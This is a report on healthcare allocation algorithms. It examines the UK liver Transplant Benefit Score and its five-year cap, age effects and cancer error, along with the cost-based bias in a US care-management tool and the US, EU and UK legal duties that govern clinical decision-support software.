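Data cannot settle which aim is right. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) recounts that a UK working group was set up in 2013 to recommend one. The group was told to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later it recommended benefit as the aim. The two goals it was given can conflict, because the patient most likely to die this month may not be the one with the most years to gain.

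### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The scheme began in March 2018. When a liver becomes available from a donor after brain death, and no patient in a higher-priority group takes it, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for each eligible patient on the national list. It makes two survival predictions and subtracts one from the other:

TBS = ∫₀^τ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀^τ S_W(t) dt, with τ = 5 years, or about 1,826 days

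S_T(t) is the predicted probability that the patient will be alive t days after receiving this liver, and S_W(t) is the probability that the patient will be alive after t days without a transplant. Each integral is the area under a survival curve, which equals the average number of days the patient would live within the five-year window. The TBS is therefore the number of days of life the transplant should add within five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

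The British Liver Trust's guide describes the calculation as a comparison of people's chances of being alive in five years, which would be a different target. Without a transplant, a patient who would die next week and one who would die in four years both have no chance of reaching five years, but the first has far more days to gain. Someone assessing a system should ask for the formula as well as the plain summary.

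The inputs are harder to identify than they should be. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives the usual count of 28 variables, but the policy that took effect in October 2025 lists 22, with 16 about the recipient and 6 about the donor. They include the recipient's age, disease group and blood results, and the donor's age, cause of death and diabetes. Some have no effect for some or all patients. The type of donor makes no difference at present because only livers from donors after brain death are scored, and in 2023 NHSBT set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer.

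A reader of either list would see that age counts but not whether being young helps or hurts. Narayanan and colleagues complain that public material about the score prominently features the inputs, although the target often matters more for fairness.

### The simulation, and what happened to deaths

Before the scheme began, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared the full score with each of its two halves. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, they describe using national registry data to build one model of survival on the waiting list (M1) and another of survival after a transplant (M2). They then took a separate group of patients, whose data had not been used to build either model, and simulated who would have received each liver under M1 alone (need), M2 alone (utility) and the two combined (benefit). They compared deaths on the waiting list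 and years of life under each rule with the registry's record of what had happened, and benefit gave the best results.

This was a better test than many allocation algorithms get. But a simulation has to estimate how long people would have lived with livers they never received, so its results depend partly on a survival model. This one also compared rules using the supply of patients and organs under the old regional system, and a national scheme was about to change that supply.

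Allen and colleagues found that, in the first two years after the launch, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001) and patients lived longer from the day they joined it (p = 0.005). Survival after transplantation did not get worse. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers a longer period and shows less consistent results. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died within a year of joining the list or left it in that time because their condition had deteriorated. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after transplantation has not changed significantly.

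It is hard to say how much of the early fall the score caused. The UK moved from regional to national sharing on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped by sending livers to high-need patients in regions that had been short of them. Also, of the roughly 6,600 liver transplants in the first ninety months, only about 2,400 used livers that patients accepted after the score had ranked the patients. Other rules mostly covered children, emergencies and livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

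American researchers got a different answer when they modelled a benefit-based system for their own country. University of Miami's *Liver Transplants* reports that average survival after transplantation over five years would rise by only about 18 days, from 4.19 to 4.24 years, while deaths on the waiting list could rise by as many as 400 a year. The researchers took this as support for treating the sickest first. The American result does not refute the British one, because waiting lists and transplant centres differ between the two countries, but it suggests that a service should simulate another country's aim at home before adopting it.

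### Who loses under a five-year limit

In 2024 a group of researchers tested how the score treats age. They took the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined their records with representative synthetic data and calculated what the score would predict for older and younger patients. The two age groups were equally ill on three standard measures of severity, but they got very different scores:

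| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row. Without a transplant, the medians differ by 598 days. With one, they differ by 26. (Subtracting the medians does not give the median scores exactly, because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians, but it comes close.)

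The limit explains the odd result in the second row. Nobody can score more than 1,826 days after a transplant, however long they will live, so a 30-year-old who would live another 30 years scores almost the same on this measure as a 65-year-old who would live another 10. The younger patient's extra years are not counted, while her better chances of surviving the wait count against her in full. Patient B in the invented example loses 15 of her 18 years this way.

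This also means that the score comes close to allocating by need, although NHSBT set out to allocate by benefit. Most patients have a predicted survival of around four and a half years after a transplant, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, so the post-transplant half of the calculation hardly separates one patient from another. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient is predicted to die without a transplant.

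The Edinburgh researchers found that some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the waiting list's minimum, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill to score that high. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* describes Sarah Meredith, then 31, who had waited two years with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. Younger adults had always waited longer than the over-60s, but the average gap had grown from about 40 days before the scheme to 156 days.

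A patient group had warned the scheme's planners in 2015 that capping survival at five years would understate what younger people stood to gain, and that the planned model did not account for how many more years of life are lost when a young person dies. The developers chose the limit because five years of follow-up data "were readily available", while longer follow-up was not. The lack of data is an understandable reason for building the model this way, but a poor reason for giving no value to survival beyond five years.

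The five-year limit probably leaves out fewer years of benefit for the very youngest adults than one might expect. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who received transplants with patients who did not, over a much longer period. People aged 30 to 49 gained 6.43 years, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30, and those aged 70 or over gained 3.67. Those aged 18 to 29 gained 4.93, partly because they survived longer without a transplant. These figures also leave out any years gained after a cutoff, and patients who get a liver may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, they suggest that a longer horizon would remove much of older patients' advantage without putting every young adult at the top.

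The first row of the table is also in doubt. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients do survive longer without a transplant. The Edinburgh researchers are less sure, and say that short follow-up and biases in waiting list data may make the predictions inaccurate. If the predictions are right, the scheme is at least rescuing the people in most immediate danger.

### A mistake about cancer

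A separate fault kept livers from patients with liver cancer. The model of survival on the waiting list predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the problem in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score.

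The cause seems to lie in the data. The developers had fitted one set of models to patients with cancer and another to patients without it, and the two groups came from different sources. Perhaps the cancer patients in the records were healthier in other ways. The models are readable regressions, but reading their weights, which helped in the case of asthma and pneumonia, would not have been enough to find the problem here. Someone had to run the same patient through both sets of models and compare the results.

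NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) mentions "unexpected results" when staff tried to update the score. These led them to examine the year of registration that the model uses as its baseline, which they agreed to change from the earliest year to the latest group of years. Revised estimates took effect in October 2022 and corrected the bias against cancer patients, but did not change the five-year limit.

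### The scheme's defence and its review

NHSBT defends the score by saying that there are too few livers and that the score saves lives. Olive McGowan, its chief nurse, told BBC News that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to the patients who need them most. Krishna Menon, who heads the British Transplantation Society, said that helping one group would always disadvantage another. Both points are fair, because if the scheme counted a whole lifetime, many older patients would move down the list and some of them would die waiting.

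But McGowan's argument supports allocating by need. A simpler score might serve that aim as well and would be easier to explain. The five-year limit is a defect if the aim is benefit instead. The scheme's defenders can reasonably choose either position, but the evidence for one does not support the other.

In 2025 NHSBT reviewed the scheme, and seven patient organisations sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often starts in early adulthood. The organisations asked NHSBT to have the calculation peer reviewed and to share it in a form patients could follow, because the weight given to each variable was unclear. They also wanted NHSBT to reconsider how the score uses age, look at life gained beyond five years now that more data existed, and count quality of life. One patient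 who had waited over three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing," but survival models count a year like that the same as any other.

The review committee went further than adjusting the window. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, which responds to a draft from September 2025, the committee recommended:

- a needs-based score that includes quality of life and more clinical factors than the UK's older severity score
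- an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a simpler, more flexible design, with a tool for calculating a patient's priority
- an appeals process for prioritisation

The first recommendation would change the aim itself, bringing the stated purpose closer to what the score has been doing. It would not be easy to carry out, since the committee found a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. The second, removing age, would only partly help. It would end the penalty younger patients suffer for surviving longer on the list, but while the five-year limit remained, they would get no credit for the decades afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect better data, or have the algorithm meet an agreed age distribution among recipients, than drop age.

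Progress has been slow. PSC Support says previously agreed adjustments had waited more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe is one of the critics who had reported the cancer error. A procedure in NHSBT's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026), effective from March 2026, still relied on the existing order of patient groups. These documents show that implementation had begun, but not that a new score had replaced the old one. Anyone relying on the scheme in December 2026 should therefore ask NHSBT which version is running.

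### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case of a wrong target is the American software that chose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments by predicting their costs for the coming year. Its makers had left race out of the inputs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

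The researchers had the scores together with the patients' later costs and medical records, which outsiders rarely get, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score. The two groups had about the same costs, so the model was well calibrated for cost, as its makers intended. But the Black patients were sicker, so it was badly calibrated for illness. At the score where the hospital automatically selected people for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

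The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so a model trained on spending learned the same pattern. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients at the cut-off would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same data with different targets. When the model predicted cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. These improvements did not require adding race to the model or using a more sophisticated algorithm. Comparing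 error rates by patient group, with cost as the outcome, would not have revealed the problem.

The British experience since then suggests that developers need to do more than replace money with a health outcome as the target. The liver score targeted survival, which is about as direct a health outcome as medicine has, and it still went wrong because of its time limit and two groups of patients whose data did not match. A hospital can use a count of chronic conditions to identify who is ill, but not who will gain from extra care.

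Researchers continue to work on predicting benefit. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* combines liver patients' survival before and after transplantation in one statistical model to estimate how much each person on the waiting list would gain over three years. Better statistics can make such estimates more accurate, but someone still has to decide how many years they should cover.

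### Questions to ask about the aim

The answers should come from the supplier in writing, with figures from real or simulated patients.

- What does the model predict, exactly, and who would come first if it were always right? "Risk" or "benefit" is not an answer. The supplier should name the outcome, the data field it comes from and the formula for the score. The hospital can then compare that with its stated purpose and check for other measures of the same construct, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness and cost.

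- Over what period does it count, and why? If the reason is that longer records were unavailable, the supplier should rank the same patients over several periods and show who changes places. A large change near the cut-off means that the choice of period is deciding who gets care, so someone with authority over the rule should make that choice openly.

- Which outcomes does the target leave out? The liver score omits pain, exhaustion and the loss of a career. A score for home care might count hospital admissions and ignore whether a person can wash. The people on the list are likely to know what is missing, and in 2015 they did.

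- Which patients does the rule exclude or describe badly? The supplier should say who was missing from the training data, whether any group has its own model, and what happens to people the score doesn't cover. The UK scheme sends one liver in ten, chosen at random at the stage where the score would apply, to a separate list for people with conditions such as unbearable itching, whose risk of dying does not capture why they need a transplant. To find mistakes like the one about cancer, a tester can take a single invented patient, change the diagnosis, and see whether the score moves in a direction that a doctor would expect.

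## Finding out which legal duties apply

A supplier may decline to say what its model predicts or which patients were missing from its data. In some places the law requires the supplier to tell a regulator, and in others it makes the hospital responsible for finding out. To learn which duties apply, a buyer can ask whether the tool is a medical device, whether it counts as high-risk AI, whether discrimination law covers its use, and whether local rules add anything. All of these laws can apply to the same tool.

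Duties under device law depend heavily on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its manufacturer states. A buyer should get that statement in writing early. If a hospital buys a tool for planning surgery and uses it to refuse surgery, regulators may not have considered that use.

### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance of 29 January, explains the exemption, which covers a product only if it meets four conditions:

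1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated readings from a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of each recommendation for herself, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

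An opaque product can lose the exemption because doctors cannot review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm and on which patients, and warn the user when a patient's data are missing or unusual. This applies even to complex or proprietary algorithms. But the FDA does not ask for every weight, so a company can probably keep its code secret and still qualify.

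One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, the labelling gives its purpose and users, and doctors have time to think. The FDA still treats it as a device because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A vendor might try to identify those variables with a post hoc explanation, but it could satisfy a reader and still misdescribe the model.

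A product that loses the exemption is still lawful if it meets the device rules, which usually require its manufacturer to get the FDA's authorisation. The FDA then sees some evidence about the tool, but the tool remains just as opaque to the nurse who uses it.

Congress also excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's list includes population health management, deciding who is eligible for health benefits, and analysing past insurance claims to predict future use of care. This exclusion probably covers both the American software that chose patients for extra care by predicted cost and tools like the one that cut Tammy Dobbs's hours. The FDA may therefore never review some of the algorithms that most affect who gets care.

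### Risk scores and urgent decisions

In 2022 the FDA indicated that software giving a risk score for a specific disease would generally be a device. Under its more relaxed 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the guidance gives examples of scores the FDA will leave alone, but does not make scoring permissible in every case.

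| Software | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Will not enforce the device rules |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates deaths and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan it | Will not enforce the device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Device |
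| Sounds an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre | Device |

Urgency explains most of the differences in the table. The FDA reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows when people are in a hurry.

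The National Law Review noted that the FDA's 6 January guidance had removed most of the language that automatically disqualified urgent software for failing to support the clinician's judgement, but had left it in one place. The FDA deleted that reference on 29 January. Urgent tools still don't qualify if the clinician has no time to review them, so the change will rarely help a deterioration alert or an emergency triage score qualify.

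The FDA's lung transplant example comes closest to allocation, but a hospital should read it narrowly. It describes a score that helps a doctor and patient plan an operation. Using the same score to decide which of two candidates to list would be a different intended use, even though the calculation would be identical. The FDA's guidance is also not binding, and the agency can change its enforcement policy without a new statute.

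### Software that reorders imaging queues

Some software checks scans for signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. It does not qualify for the exemption because it analyses images. FDA's *Product Classification* has a class for such software, defined as software that helps prioritise time-sensitive detection and diagnosis by analysing medical images.

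The regulation for this class, in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires manufacturers to report performance tests. They must give the algorithm's accuracy, with its statistical uncertainty, and show that the triage works, for instance by showing that radiologists reach the prioritised images sooner. They must also break down the test cases by relevant factors such as disease stage and scanner.

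These are sensible requirements, but the example of faster review measures only the patients who move up. Suppose 30 scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read, and the software moves five from the back to the front. Everyone else waits 30 minutes longer. If the software missed a bleed on the scan that had been first, that patient is worse off than she would have been without the software. A buyer should also ask how long missed cases wait.

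### Discrimination by decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule under it, 45 CFR 92.210, says covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of patient care decision support tools. They also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify any tool whose inputs measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule as it stood in February 2026.

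The Section 1557 rule covers both automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, so it applies to a paper triage chart as well as to AI. DLA Piper (2024) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, interprets it to include tools for the "allocation of resources".

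These duties fall on the hospital, which may not know the algorithm's inputs, though the supplier usually does. DLA Piper explains that HHS expected hospitals to learn about these inputs partly from disclosures that developers of certified record software must make until 28 December 2026.

The duty to identify tools also has a gap, because it depends on a tool's inputs. A hospital checking the cost-based software for race variables would have found none. The general prohibition still applied, but no one could invoke it until someone noticed the unequal results.

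Section 92.210 remains in force in December 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

HHS may not enforce 92.210. Before hospitals had to comply with the new duties in May 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) warned that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear. Public cases of HHS enforcing 92.210 are hard to find, though there may have been some.

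In July 2026 HHS also ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, the older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy has unequal effects, regardless of intent. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* points out that the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal 92.210. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI. HHS could therefore become reluctant to act against a tool that unintentionally harms Black patients, as the cost-based software did.

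A hospital should still keep a register of its tools and their inputs, because the duty exists and a later administration could enforce it more strictly. The register will also help the hospital test for unequal results, though legal pressure to run those tests has weakened.

### State laws

State legislators introduced more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. A hospital group that works in several states may have different legal duties for the same product.

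Two Texas laws from 2025 are typical of the milder approach. One lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they review the records it produces and tell patients they are using it. The other requires health care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, though in an emergency they can tell them afterwards. Arizona's 2025 law concerns insurers and requires a medical director to review certain denials personally. None of these laws requires proof that the tool ranks patients well.

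Utah is considering something much more demanding. On 24 November 2026 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
- A directive system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action.
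- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state that includes regular audits. The draft also defines meaningful review. A provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. Review doesn't count if it checks only a sample, if outputs go ahead unless someone stops them, or if the clinician has too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

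Many hospitals describe a tool as advisory because a nurse can overrule it, even if she has only 20 seconds to do so. Utah would look at whether she could actually judge the tool's output.

Hospitals would also have to record each tool's class, the version in use, the patients it covers, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about failures, and who answers legal claims. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would have some protection from a malpractice claim if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error, but the hospital and developer would not. This would give hospitals a reason to worry about opacity, because a tool that shows clinicians less may protect them while leaving the hospital to answer for choosing it.

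The draft has no bill number and is not law. Even so, a hospital elsewhere could adopt the record-keeping questions tomorrow at little cost.

### The European Union

A 2017 EU regulation on medical devices covers software for diagnosis, prediction, prognosis and treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess the manufacturer's case for software in class IIa or above. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review.

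The AI Act of 2024 adds a category of high-risk AI, and an allocation algorithm can enter it in two ways. One is through device law, if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs this independent assessment. The other is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Two of its entries matter here:

- AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, or triages patients in emergency healthcare.
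- AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

A state formula that sets hours of home care would fit the entry on eligibility if it counts as AI, which it might not. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A hand-written formula like the one in Arkansas could therefore fall outside the Act even if it cuts someone's care in half. It is also unclear whether a liver-matching model fits the entry, because it ranks patients whom doctors have already found eligible.

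The Act exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they do only a narrow procedural task or otherwise pose no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes using their personal data to evaluate their health. A triage score does this, so its supplier should not expect to qualify for the exemption.

The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The hospital, as deployer, must follow those instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.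 For Annex III uses, the hospital must tell patients when a system helps make decisions about them, and public hospitals must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Medical devices fall under the later date, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* noted when negotiators reached their deal in May.

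In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to device law that would remove medical devices from the part of the Act that directly imposes these duties. A buyer should check whether that proposal has been adopted before relying on the 2028 date.

Besides the Act, existing EU directives prohibit racial discrimination in healthcare, including neutral rules that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, and national laws add protections for age and disability. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should make it easier to find such rules.

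### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law with a high-risk category. In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British regulations derive from older EU directives that contained little about software. As a result, many products that calculate a score from information a clinician enters fall into class I, the lowest risk class. The manufacturer can declare that such a product meets the rules without an independent assessment. Registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the company has checked the model.

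The National Health Service in England has two clinical safety standards that partly fill the gap. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. They must also keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that the software is acceptably safe for its use. The standards apply whether or not the software is a medical device.

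DCB0160 is especially useful for an allocation algorithm because it requires the hospital to consider its own staff, patients and way of working. A supplier may not know, for example, that the hospital has only one triage nurse at night. But these standards concern harm, and a hospital could log software failure as a hazard and forget that it should also log the risk that the software works but the wrong patients wait.

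The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination in services in Great Britain. It prohibits unjustified policies that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally, so on this point it now requires more of a hospital than Title VI does. Public bodies must also consider equality when they design and run a service, including one that relies on a score.

The rules on healthcare AI are likely to change, though nobody can say when. The MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on regulating it. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public or clinicians, but the result still reflects poorly on the existing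 rules.

The Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026. The RCR, the professional body for radiologists, lists the report's main recommendations as faster access to safe products, continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information, and tougher powers to protect patients. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* describes another recommendation, to authorise new products in stages, much as learner drivers are licensed. That could suit a triage score, whose effects show up only when real patients are waiting. The government and the MHRA have yet to decide what to accept, so a hospital can't rely on these recommendations yet.

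### One triage score in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company sells emergency departments a tool that scores how urgently patients need care. A nurse enters the patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature. A machine-learning model returns an urgency level from 1 to 5, and the software immediately reorders the list of waiting patients. The nurse can change the level afterwards. The company keeps the model's weights and test results secret.

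| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Probably. The decision is urgent, and the nurse cannot review its basis. | Yes, in class IIa or higher, with independent assessment. | Probably, but perhaps only in class I. |
| Is it high-risk AI? | Federal law has no such category. | Yes, as emergency triage and as a device. | The law has no such category. |
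| Does discrimination law apply? | Yes. Age is an input, so the hospital must also try to reduce the risk under 92.210. | Yes, under EU directives and national law. | Yes, under the Equality Act. |
| Do local rules add duties? | It depends on the state. Texas requires disclosure. | National law may add some. | In England, both safety standards apply. |

In the United States, the company would have a weak case for calling the score administrative software that only manages a queue, because the level determines how soon a doctor sees someone who may be dying. The vital signs are not a problem unless the score is connected to a continuous monitor, since the FDA generally does not regard single readings at a visit as a pattern. The hospital should ask for the product's FDA authorisation and compare the authorised use with its own.

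If Utah passed its draft, a score that moves patients before the nurse has looked might count as directive, and would then need an agreement with the state. The same model could count as assistive if the screen waited for the nurse to confirm each level and she had the time and information to disagree.

In the EU the score falls into both high-risk groups, which have different application dates, so it is safer to prepare for the earlier date, December 2027. Medical device law already applies, so the hospital can ask for the certificate from the body that assessed the product. A British hospital may find that no such body was involved, in which case it would have to put more work into its own safety case.

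### What the law leaves to the hospital

Even if every entry in that table is in order, the score could still perform badly in a particular emergency department. For example, its developers may have tested it in cities with young populations, while this hospital serves a retirement town. American device rules mainly concern the manufacturer's evidence. For exempt software, the FDA wants the labelling to describe the test patients, and it leaves clinicians to judge whether those patients resemble their own.

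These laws also don't specify how good a triage score must be. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. A single threshold may not make sense, because the harm from a mistake depends on how long the queue is and what the nurses would have done without the score.

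The law mostly doesn't govern which aim a service chooses when it allocates care. For example, a hospital could lawfully rank the same patients by how much they need treatment or by how much they would benefit from it. A regulator can check that a model predicts what its maker claims, but will rarely ask whether a service should rank people by that prediction.

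## Getting evidence from the supplier and outside assessors

A hospital deciding whether a score suits its patients needs evidence, and the supplier holds most of it. Suppliers often refuse to hand over source code, but this matters less than it seems to, because code mainly shows how a program turns inputs into outputs. Even with the code, the hospital would still need to find out which patients' data the developers used, who paid for the work, and what went wrong at the last place that installed the tool.

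### What to request instead of source code

| Item | What the supplier should provide |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision the tool supports, the patients and staff it is for, and any uses the supplier advises against |
| Prediction target | The exact outcome, the data field it comes from and the period it covers |
| Training population | The hospitals and years behind the records, the number of patients in each main group, and which patients the developers left out |
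| Inputs | Every variable, and what the software does when one is missing |
| Test results | Sensitivity, positive predictive value, AUC and calibration, with patient numbers, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Known failures | Complaints, recalls, withdrawn versions, and patients for whom the tool works badly |
| Funding | Who paid for development, and whether anyone earns more when the tool selects fewer patients |
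| Update history | Each version, its date, what changed, and whether the developers repeated the tests |
| Monitoring plan | What the supplier measures after installation, how often, and what result would make it withdraw the tool |

Missing inputs cause more trouble than people expect. If the software treats an absent blood test as a normal one, a patient may rank lower because nobody had time to take her blood. How the supplier is paid can also matter a great deal. In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, for example, vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied care.

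A supplier that reports no known failures has probably not looked for any. The buyer should ask how many tests the supplier ran, because one that tested its model at ten hospitals can make it look good by reporting only the best three results.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

For almost two years, many American hospitals have been able to get much of this information without negotiating for it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

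From January 2025, an ONC rule called HTI-1 required developers to give users 31 items of information about any predictive tool they supplied with certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these "source attributes" covered, including the names of the developer and funder, the tool's purpose, its intended patients, its training data and test results, its known risks, and the plans for maintaining it. People often call a document with this kind of information a model card. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

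On 28 October 2026 ONC published another rule, HTI-5, which removes both duties. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Developers will no longer have to display the information, review it regularly or keep it up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

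Officials gave their reasons at length when they proposed the change, in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025):

- Developers had told them that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.
- They knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at any of it, or that it had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data.
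- They had once predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, and had found no sign of such benefits.
- The duties fell on developers of certified record software, while other technology companies selling similar tools escaped them.
- Developers found the duties burdensome, and a presidential order of January 2025 had called for removing barriers to American AI.

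The lack of public evidence is a weak reason for the proposal. The duty was less than a year old when officials wrote it, and hospitals did not have to report whether they had read the model cards. If a hospital committee read one and decided against a tool, the public would probably never have heard about it. The claim about busy clinicians is believable, though it came from the companies that had to do the paperwork. The complaint about unequal treatment is fairer. It could equally have justified extending the duty to everyone, but ASTP/ONC said it lacked the legal power to do so.

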